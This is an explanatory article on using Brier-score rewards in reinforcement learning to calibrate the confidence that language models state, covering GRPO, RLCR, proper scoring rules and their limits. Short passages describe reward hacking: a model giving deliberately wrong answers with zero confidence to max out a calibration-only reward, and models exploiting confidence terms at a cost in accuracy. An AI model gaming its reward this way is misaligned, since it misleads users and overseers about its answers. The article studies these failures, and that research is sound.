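# Brier-score rewards for stated confidence, and why they can fail to calibrate an overconfident language model

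## Stated confidence, calibration and the Brier reward

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question and also write how likely the answer is to be right, such as "0.8" or "80%". This number is the model's stated confidence, which most of the literature calls verbalised confidence. It is useful when it is calibrated; for example, about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be right. A user can then accept the answers above some threshold and pass the rest to a larger model or a human expert. Current models tend to state numbers that are too high.

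One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can include a penalty from weather forecasting called the Brier score, which is lowest on average when a forecaster states the true probability. This property alone does not guarantee that a trained model will state true probabilities, because the result also depends on how the training works and how the model behaves before it.

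### How a model writes a probability

The prompt instructs the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to write four labelled parts in order: its reasoning, a final answer, an analysis of where the solution could be wrong, and a confidence level between 0 and 1. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask for a score from 0 to 10. In one of their sample questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs in a week. It answers 540, with confidence 10. A script extracts the number, and a checker compares the answer with the reference solution.

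The model writes its confidence the way it writes any other text, by assigning a probability to each number it could write next and sampling one. The stated confidence is therefore different from the probability of stating it. For example, a model might state 0.95 in nine responses out of ten and 0.6 in the tenth. Training changes the probability that the model states each number.

Other methods compute confidence from the network's token probabilities instead of having the model write it out. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, define confidence as the probability of the token that carries the decision, such as "yes" when the model has answered yes. That doesn't work for long free-form answers, so Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, follow such answers with the prompt "Is this answer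 correct? Answer only Yes/No" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that stated confidence has a practical advantage over both methods because it takes a single generation and no access to the network's internals.

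A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ widely. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked the chat version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, about each of the four options in a set of exam-style questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 when they measured confidence by the probability of the token "true" and 0.65 when they used the percentage the model wrote. Earlier work they cite had found that stated confidence was the better measure for chat models. A result about token probabilities is therefore only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

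### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Let c be the stated confidence and z the outcome, with z = 1 if the answer is right and z = 0 if it is wrong. The success probability p is the probability that z = 1, given everything that the stated confidence can depend on (the question, the reasoning and the answer, as far as the network can use them). A written answer is already either right or wrong, but as Damani and colleagues note, a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which, and p describes that uncertainty. Roughly, p is the share of right answers among all the cases that the network cannot tell apart from this one.

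The table below gives ten invented answers, six of them right, with three different sets of stated confidences.

| Answer | z | Overconfident c | Constant c | Corrected c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
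| 9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **ECE** | | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. In the overconfident column, the answers marked 0.9 are right 80% of the time and those marked 0.7 are right 40% of the time, so both confidence levels are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. Because confidence is too high in both bins, the ECE equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy, 0.80 − 0.60, a shortcut that helps in reading published numbers. Real evaluations use far more answers and usually ten bins, and the ECE depends somewhat on where the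 bin edges fall.

The constant column has zero ECE because it attaches 0.6 to every answer, which matches the overall accuracy, but it gives a user no way to pick out the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues use the same case to explain why they report a second measure. The constant column lacks discrimination, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The overconfident column has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Every pair ties in the constant column, which gives 0.5, the value for chance. AUROC does not depend on the absolute level of confidence, so the corrected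 column scores the same as the overconfident one.

The Brier score is the squared difference (c − z)², averaged over the answers, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The constant column scores slightly better than the overconfident one, 0.24 against 0.25, although it contains no information about which answers are wrong. A training run that lowers the Brier score may therefore have taught the model to recognise its mistakes, or it may only have lowered all its stated confidences towards the average.

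### Training by reward

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradients. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The algorithm samples responses and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. It then changes the network to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

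Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the variant behind most of the work on stated confidence, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes G responses to one question. Damani and colleagues use G = 32.
2. A program gives each response a reward Rᵢ.
3. The advantage of response i is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε), where R̄ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
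4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the effect of any single update.

The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. The same advantage applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, the answer and the digits of the stated confidence.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard recipe for training models to reason, the reward is just z. Suppose a group has two right responses, with confidences 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong responses with the same two confidences. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, regardless of the confidences.

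Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which adds the negative of the Brier score:

R = z − (c − z)²

The four extreme cases show what each part of the formula does.

| Answer | c | RLVR reward, z | Brier reward, −(c − z)² | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

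Under the Brier reward alone, a wrong answer with confidence 0 earns the same reward as a right answer with confidence 1. A model could therefore earn the maximum by deliberately giving bad answers and stating zero confidence in them. Damani and colleagues raise this risk about earlier methods that trained only for calibration. The correctness term in RLCR gives the right answer one more point than the wrong one. In the group of four, the RLCR rewards are 0.99, 0.91, −0.81 and −0.49, with a mean of 0.15. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.84, +0.76, −0.96 and −0.64. Confidence now affects the update, so the wrong response at 0.9 loses more probability than the wrong response at 0.7.

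Their training differs from this outline in two ways. They don't divide by the standard deviation, and they say that omitting this step might help the model learn from examples of extreme miscalibration. They also add a reward for writing the labelled parts in the required order.

### Why models arrive overconfident

Some miscalibration arises before a model is rewarded for correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When they measured confidence from token probabilities, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. For Qwen3 4B, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. When the models stated their confidence as percentages, all six were again worse calibrated after tuning. But the untuned versions already had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52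 on this measure, so tuning cannot fully explain stated overconfidence. The stated percentage was also 18 points higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

Instruction-tuned models have usually been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike in RLVR, the reward comes from a second network, called a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences between pairs of responses. Leng and colleagues tested whether this reward depends on stated confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one response in each pair as better, and appended arbitrary confidence scores, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same good response, a reward model called ArmoRM gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward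 in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy a higher reward in 89. For bad responses, where low confidence would be appropriate, it still favored the high-confidence copy in 2,598 cases and the low-confidence copy in 374. When the bad response had a high confidence score and the good response a low one, ArmoRM gave the bad response the higher reward in 1,754 of 2,952 cases, compared with 231 when neither response had a confidence score.

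All the reward models tested in this set-up, which included an instruction asking for a confidence score, tended to score high confidence above low confidence. Without the instruction, this tendency was weaker. It nearly vanished for ArmoRM on bad responses (1,510 to 1,358) and reversed for StableLM 2 12B Chat.

Leng and colleagues also have some evidence that a reward model's bias can pass to the language model. They trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, against an ordinary reward model, using some prompts that asked for a confidence score. When the trained model answered directly, without written reasoning, its ECE was higher than before training on five of six test sets. Its AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, so its stated confidence had become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect was smaller on a second model, Mistral-7B. Training Llama3-8B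 on prompts that never asked for a score gave mixed results, which is consistent with the damage coming from rewarding the score itself.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers some evidence that much of the overstatement comes from a small set of components inside the network, which produce a stated confidence largely independent of whether the answer is correct. Adjusting just ten of them improved calibration a lot. All the models were instruction-tuned, and the paper doesn't establish how much of the mechanism comes from that tuning.

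RLVR does not correct any of this, because its right-or-wrong reward does not depend on stated confidence. An answer with p = 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.3 under RLVR whether the model states 0.3, 0.95 or no confidence at all. Under RLCR, the same answer has an expected reward of 0.09 with c = 0.3 and −0.33 with c = 0.95.

It is less clear whether RLVR worsens overconfidence or leaves it unchanged. Xie and colleagues argue that RLVR should worsen it, because ordinary training on text pushes token probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, whereas reward training keeps raising the probability of whatever earned slightly more reward. Yaldiz and colleagues found little change. Their models' token probabilities were near 1 both before and after GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. ECE did fall, from 29.9 to 24.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B on a commonsense test, but a 6-point rise in accuracy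 accounts for the improvement.

For stated confidence, there is also evidence in the other direction. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and found lower ECE afterwards on all its reasoning benchmarks, with less consistent results on factual questions. The improvement arose differently in two of the models. On competition mathematics, DeepCoder-14B's ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.22 while its accuracy rose from 47% to 58%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and so barely changed, from about 0.81 to 0.80. Skywork-32B's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.18 although its accuracy was 14 points below that of its starting model, so under the same assumption its mean stated confidence fell by about 20 points. Reinforcement learning without a calibration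 reward can evidently lower stated confidence in some cases. However, the reward does not encourage this, and Wang and colleagues found that the models that enter RLCR training still mostly state a few high values.

### The inference under test

The case for expecting RLCR to repair such a model runs as follows.

1. **For any given answer, the expected Brier reward is highest at c = p.** This is a mathematical property of the squared error, and it holds whatever model is doing the forecasting.
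2. **Training moves the model towards that peak.** This is a claim about what GRPO does with a finite number of sampled responses, starting from a model that already has strong habits. It does not follow from the location of the peak.
3. **Adding a reward for correctness leaves the peak where it was.** Damani and colleagues prove this for RLCR. It isn't true of every combination of the two goals: *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed rewards led models to exploit the confidence term and to lose accuracy, mostly on harder questions.
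4. **What the model learns on the training questions carries over to new ones.** Only experiments can settle this. Damani and colleagues report better calibration on unfamiliar datasets, with errors that are often still high in absolute terms.

Therefore, a model trained with the RLCR reward becomes calibrated.

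## What a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For stated confidence it consists of two functions of c: the reward S(c, 1) for a right answer and the reward S(c, 0) for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward for stating c is

E(c, p) = p · S(c, 1) + (1 − p) · S(c, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every p, no value of c has a higher expected reward than c = p. It is strictly proper if every other value of c has a lower expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952 and the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

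The RLVR reward, z, is proper but not strictly proper, because its expected value is the same for every stated confidence c.

Some natural-looking penalties, such as the absolute error, are not proper. With a reward of −|c − z| and an answer with p = 0.7, the expected reward is −0.42 for stating 0.7 and −0.30 for stating 1. Whenever p is above 0.5, stating 1 maximises the expected reward, so a model that optimised it perfectly would be badly overconfident. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, makes the rule proper.

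### The proof for the Brier score

With probability p the answer is right and the squared error is (c − 1)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and the squared error is c². The expected score is therefore:

1. E[(c − z)²] = p(c − 1)² + (1 − p)c²
2. = pc² − 2pc + p + c² − pc², after multiplying out
3. = c² − 2pc + p, because the two pc² terms cancel
4. = (c² − 2pc + p²) + (p − p²), after adding and subtracting p²
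5. = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, (c − p)², is zero at c = p and positive everywhere else. The second, p(1 − p), does not depend on c, so the expected Brier score has a single minimum, at the true probability. For an answer with p = 0.3, the minimum is 0.21, and stating 0.95 adds 0.65² = 0.4225 to it.

A language model samples its confidence, so its expected Brier score exceeds the minimum by the average of (c − p)² over the values it might write. That average equals the squared gap between the mean stated confidence and p, plus the variance of the stated confidence. A model whose mean confidence equals p can therefore still score badly. If p = 0.6 and the model randomly writes 1 in 60% of its responses and 0 in the rest, its expected Brier score is 0.48, twice the 0.24 it would get by always writing 0.6.

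Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove the corresponding result for a model that can write only a fixed list of numbers. The best policy always states the available number nearest to p. On a scale of whole percentages, an answer with p = 0.667 should get 67%, and rounding adds at most 0.000025 to the expected score. The nearest number is guaranteed to be best only under rules like Brier's, which penalize overstating and understating by equal amounts equally. For a wider family of rewards, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows only that the best number is one of the two on either side of p.

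### Proper rules as convex curves

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single picture covers all of them. Let G(p) be the expected reward of a forecaster who states the true probability. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The two rewards can be recovered from the curve:

S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c)

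S(c, 0) = G(c) − cG′(c)

where G′ is the slope. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains this with a tangent line.

 

In the example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster states 0.4. If we draw the tangent to the curve at 0.4, its height at probability 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at probability 0 is the reward if it doesn't. For the Brier curve, these rewards are −(1 − 0.4)² = −0.36 and −0.4² = −0.16.

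The height of the same line at any p is the expected reward for stating 0.4 when the true probability is p. A strictly convex curve, one that bends upwards everywhere, lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact. Stating c when the true probability is p therefore earns less than G(p) unless c = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, any proper rule has a convex G, because G(p) is the maximum at p of a family of straight lines, one for each c, and the maximum of such a family is always convex.

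Leonard Savage published this form in 1971. McCarthy had already characterised the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous, more general version, in which a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex curve in this way, apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores.

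### Proper rules as weights on decisions

A second description is closer to how a user acts on a stated confidence. Suppose the user accepts an answer when c is above a threshold t, and that accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of t while rejecting a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t. The expected loss is (1 − p)t from accepting and p(1 − t) from rejecting, so accepting has the lower expected loss exactly when p > t. The stated confidence leads this user to the better decision if c and p are on the same side of t.

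One threshold gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, because every c on the correct side costs the same. Adding up the charges over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) on each, gives a total charge of

- ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt from c to 1 for a right answer
- ∫ t w(t) dt from 0 to c for a wrong answer

If every interval of thresholds has some weight, the rule is strictly proper. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that every proper scoring rule is a special case of this method of comparing forecasters, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under some restrictive assumptions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the construction to how a Fourier transform builds a signal out of simple waves.

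The two descriptions are linked because the weight at a threshold t is G″(t), the curvature of G at t, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. The table describes three common rules in both ways.

| Rule | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | G(p) | Weight w(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 2 |
| Logarithmic | ln c | ln(1 − c) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1 / (t(1 − t)) |
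| Spherical | c / √(c² + (1 − c)²) | (1 − c) / √(c² + (1 − c)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2) |

The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, where the weight grows without limit, and the spherical score puts more weight in the middle than at the ends. These weights also determine how steeply each reward changes when c is close to 1.

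Stating 0.95 confidence in an answer with p = 0.3 changes the decisions only of users whose thresholds lie between those two numbers. The penalty is the sum of their losses, which under the Brier weighting is 0.4225, as before.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions* applies the same idea to language models. It builds rewards from a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a positive expected score only when p is above t, and averaging the quiz score over many values of t produces a proper reward for stated confidence.

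All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best forecast, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose 90% of a set of answers are right. Stating 0.99 confidence in every answer gives a Brier score of 0.098, and stating 0.7 gives 0.130, where lower is better, so the overconfident forecast wins. Logarithmic loss reverses the order, giving 0.470 for 0.99 and 0.441 for 0.7. Because a model in training is never at the optimum, propriety alone does not determine which rule to train with.

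### Murphy's decomposition

The identity in the proof applies to a single answer with a known p. In practice, we can't observe p. We have only a set of answers, each with a stated confidence and a verdict of correct or incorrect. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score of such a set into three parts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's, and the identity above provides another.

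Group the answers by stated confidence. Let group k contain a share sₖ of the answers, all with confidence cₖ, and let aₖ be the fraction of them that are right. Let ā be the overall accuracy. Within each group the identity holds with aₖ in place of p, so the group's Brier score is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second term gives

Brier score = Σ sₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ sₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

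- **Calibration error** is the first sum. It is zero when every stated confidence matches the accuracy of its group. Meteorologists call it reliability, confusingly, since a high value is bad.
- **Resolution** is the second sum, which lowers the score. It measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and it is zero if the answers marked 0.9 are right no more often than those marked 0.7.
- **Base uncertainty** is ā(1 − ā), the score from stating the overall accuracy every time.

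For the ten answers in the earlier table, the overconfident column has a calibration error of 0.05, a resolution of 0.04 and a base uncertainty of 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25. The corrected column has the same resolution and no calibration error, so its score is 0.20.

Siegert shows that the first two parts are also differences between scores. Calibration error is the improvement in score from replacing every stated confidence with the observed accuracy of its group. Resolution is the amount by which those corrected confidences beat a constant forecast of ā. The parts add up exactly only if all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Sorting many different values into ten bins leaves a remainder, which is largely avoided when a model states only a few round numbers.

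Resolution is closely related to discrimination, but it depends on how the answers are grouped by stated confidence, not on the order of the confidence values. A model that gave low confidence to its correct answers and high confidence to its incorrect ones would therefore have excellent resolution but an AUROC below 0.5. Its error would appear in the calibration term.

Base uncertainty also changes during training. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, this term falls from 0.24 to 0.19, so its Brier score can fall even if the model gets no better at stating its confidence.

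### Most of the gain can come from one constant

Suppose half the questions are easy for a model, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.3, so its overall accuracy is 60%. The table compares four ways of stating confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on easy, 0.90 on hard | 0.1813 | 0.09 | 0.3313 | 0.325 | 0.81 |
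| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.3 on hard | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |

Changing the stated confidence from "always 0.95" to "always 0.6" improves the score by 0.1225, and changing it again to the true probabilities improves it by another 0.09. A model can therefore get about 58% of the available gain by changing one constant, without learning anything about which questions are hard. That change also lowers its ECE from 0.35 to zero, which looks like complete success on the most commonly reported measure.

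The model in the second row separates easy questions from hard ones as well as the ideal forecaster does, but it states 0.95 confidence on the easy ones and 0.90 on the hard ones. Its Brier score is much worse than that of the model that always writes 0.6.

The proportions depend on the starting point. For a model that always states the same number, the gain from correcting that number is the squared distance between it and overall accuracy. The gain from discrimination is the variance of p across questions. Here the distance is 0.35 and the standard deviation of p is 0.30, so correcting the constant gains slightly more (0.1225 compared with 0.09). If the model had started at 0.85, the distance would have been 0.25 and discrimination would have gained more. The more overconfident the model is at the start, the more it can improve its Brier reward by lowering its stated confidence on every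 question equally.

### The limits of the guarantee

The proof identifies the optimum for a fixed p, but it does not cover the path that training takes. In reinforcement learning, p changes during training. Damani and colleagues point out that stated confidence has to keep adapting as the model gets better at the task, and they suggest that this might make the learned behaviour more robust.

Researchers often assume that training will reach the scoring rule's optimum. Li and colleagues base their method on the intuition that classifiers trained on the Brier score "naturally become calibrated during training". The method computes the expected Brier score over all the confidence values the model might write, from 0 to 100, and adjusts the network directly to reduce it. They tested it on three open models of similar size, using HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Expected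 calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B. The same theorem applies to all three models, so the difference must come from something else, such as the starting model or the course of training.

The guarantee is also limited because p depends on what the network can tell apart. If the model in the example above cannot distinguish its easy questions from its hard ones, then p is 0.6 for every answer. Always reporting 0.6 is then honest, and a strictly proper rule gives no reason to expect a more informative report. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves more generally that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a resolution part, and that a better-informed forecaster gains through resolution.

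The value of p also depends on what information is taken as given. Li and colleagues define p as the probability of a right answer given the question, so if a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, p is 0.6 for every attempt. But the model writes its confidence after its reasoning and answer, and one attempt may contain an obvious contradiction that another lacks. Given the full text, p might be 0.2 for the attempt with the contradiction and 0.9 for the other. A model can therefore be calibrated given only the question and still ignore useful evidence in its own solution.

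Finally, the model may be unable to state the true probabilities. Suppose the model that writes 0.95 on easy questions and 0.90 on hard ones can only raise or lower both numbers by the same amount. It gets its best Brier score, 0.226, by writing 0.625 and 0.575, which are far from the true 0.9 and 0.3. Always writing 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but would score worse, at 0.24. Among the forecasts available to a restricted model, the one with the best score can therefore be less calibrated than one with a worse score.

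*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data by minimising the logarithmic loss, and the user guide of the software library scikit-learn had described its predictions as well calibrated by default. In the example, negative cases are spread evenly over values of x from −3 to 1, and positive cases from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps, and the best-fitting one predicts 0.67 at x = 0.5, where only half the cases are positive. Logistic regression could also fit a flat curve that predicts 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated. The sloping curve has a lower loss because it gains more from separating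 positive cases from negative ones than it loses through miscalibration.

### When a low loss does imply calibration

Błasiok and colleagues conclude that a trained model is calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much, even if those outputs are far from the true probabilities.

Under a strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its stated confidences, such as replacing every 0.95 with 0.6, lowers its expected loss. That replacement lowers the expected loss if the answers marked 0.95 are right 60% of the time, but if they are right 95% of the time, no other label does better, because the loss is proper. For the Brier score, the largest reduction in expected loss that relabelling can achieve equals Murphy's calibration error.

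Arbitrary relabelling would be hard for a neural network to implement, because it would have to treat 0.94 and 0.95 in completely different ways. The main theorem therefore allows only gradual adjustments. An adjustment replaces a confidence c with c + η(c), where η(c) can change by no more than c does. For example, if two confidences differ by 0.05, their corrections can differ by at most 0.05.

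- The **post-processing gap** is the largest reduction in expected Brier score that any such adjustment achieves.
- The **smooth calibration error** is the largest value of E[(z − c)η(c)] over gradual functions η between −1 and 1. It is large when answers in some region of confidence are consistently right more often, or less often, than stated.

For every forecaster and every distribution of questions,

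(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

Adding an adjustment η(c) to the stated confidence c changes the expected Brier score by −2E[(z − c)η(c)] + E[η(c)²]. The second term is never negative, so the score cannot fall by more than twice the smooth calibration error. For the other bound, let β = E[(z − c)η(c)] for any η. Using βη as the adjustment makes the first term −2β² and the second at most β², so the score falls by at least β².

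The model that always writes 0.95 at 60% accuracy has a smooth calibration error of 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 everywhere near 0.95 is a permitted adjustment, and it lowers the Brier score by 0.1225, exactly the lower bound. A model that meets the condition therefore cannot be uniformly overconfident. If a model is still uniformly overconfident after training with a Brier reward, the training has missed an easy improvement.

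The condition is a much weaker test of discrimination. The model that writes 0.625 and 0.575 for true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has an ECE of 0.275, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.007. Its two confidence values are so close that any gradual adjustment must change both by nearly the same amount, and moving each by 0.025 would make the model always state 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated. A model can come very close to meeting the condition even if it expresses everything it has learned about its mistakes within a narrow range of confidence values.

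Błasiok and colleagues give a theorem and two informal arguments for why a trained network might satisfy the condition. The theorem covers training that minimises the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If every gradual adjustment of an available network is also available, and adds at most one unit of complexity, then the network that minimises this sum has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. Informally, they argue that a few extra layers can carry out such an adjustment, so engineers who train state-of-the-art networks would already have found the improvement. They also conjecture that gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, can easily find such an adjustment by itself.

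In the evidence they cite, early, much smaller networks were well calibrated, a later generation of image classifiers was not, and recent image classifiers and language models trained to predict text often are. They attribute the middle generation's poor calibration to training sets so small that a network could fit them almost perfectly. An adjustment that would have helped on new data therefore brought no improvement on the training data.

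This condition also differs from a gradient close to zero, the usual sign that training has finished. The best-fitting S-curve in the logistic regression example has a gradient of exactly zero, yet a gradual adjustment would still improve it. A reinforcement learning run may therefore not meet the condition even after its reward has levelled off.

These arguments are based on ordinary classifiers, which output a probability as a number, so gradient descent can calculate how the loss would change if that number were slightly lower. When a language model instead writes its confidence, GRPO provides no direct information about the numbers it did not write. A large language model can almost certainly represent the rule "write 0.6 wherever you would have written 0.95", but the conjecture that training finds such a rule by itself concerns gradient descent on a loss, and does not automatically apply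 to learning from sampled rewards.

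## The slope of the Brier reward near certainty

Gradient methods adjust a network in proportion to the slope of its score, so learning is slow where the score is flat. Whether the Brier score is flat near 0 and 1, as is often claimed, depends on whether the network adjusts the confidence itself, a logit that sets the confidence, or the probability of writing one number instead of another. If the score is flat there, a model that starts at a confidence of 0.99 gets almost no push towards a calibrated one.

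### The slope in the confidence itself

Suppose that training can raise or lower c directly. The expected Brier reward is −(c − p)² − p(1 − p), so its slope in c is

−2(c − p)

This slope is zero only at c = p, and its size grows with the error, up to a maximum of 2 when c = 1 and the answer is certain to be wrong. The claim is therefore false for the slope with respect to c, which is largest where the overconfidence is worst.

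The logarithmic score has a much steeper slope near the ends. Its expected reward is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), with slope

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / (c(1 − c))

As c approaches 1, this grows without limit unless p is also 1. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward to train a model to state its confidence. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method clips c to a range that stops just short of 0 and 1, and the reward is flat beyond those limits.

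Both slopes are cases of one formula, w(c)(p − c), where w is the threshold weight from the earlier table of scoring rules. The reward for a right answer has slope (1 − c)w(c), the reward for a wrong one has slope −c·w(c), and averaging these slopes with probabilities p and 1 − p gives the formula. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* states the same condition in terms of the rewards. The slope of the right-answer reward divided by c − 1 must equal the slope of the wrong-answer reward divided by c, and this quotient must never be positive.

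The difference comes mainly from wrong answers. At a stated confidence of c = 0.99, the slope for a wrong answer is −1.98 under the Brier reward and −100 under the logarithmic reward. For a right answer, the slopes are +0.02 and +1.01, respectively. If the probability of a right answer is p = 0.6, the average slope is −0.78 under the Brier reward and −39.4 under the logarithmic reward.

### The slope in a logit

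Many networks produce an unbounded number, the logit v, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, c = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Raising v by 2.3 moves c from 0.5 to 0.91 in the middle of the curve, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 near the top.

The slope of the sigmoid is c(1 − c), so by the chain rule, a reward's slope in the logit is its slope in c multiplied by c(1 − c). The Brier slope in the logit is therefore 2(p − c)c(1 − c), which approaches zero as c approaches 0 or 1. The logarithmic slope becomes p − c, because c(1 − c) cancels the denominator. The table gives all four slopes for an answer with p = 0.6.

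| c | Brier, in c | Brier, in the logit | Log, in c | Log, in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.050 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | −0.042 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.064 | −1.25 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.60 | −0.054 | −3.33 | −0.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.78 | −0.0077 | −39.4 | −0.39 |
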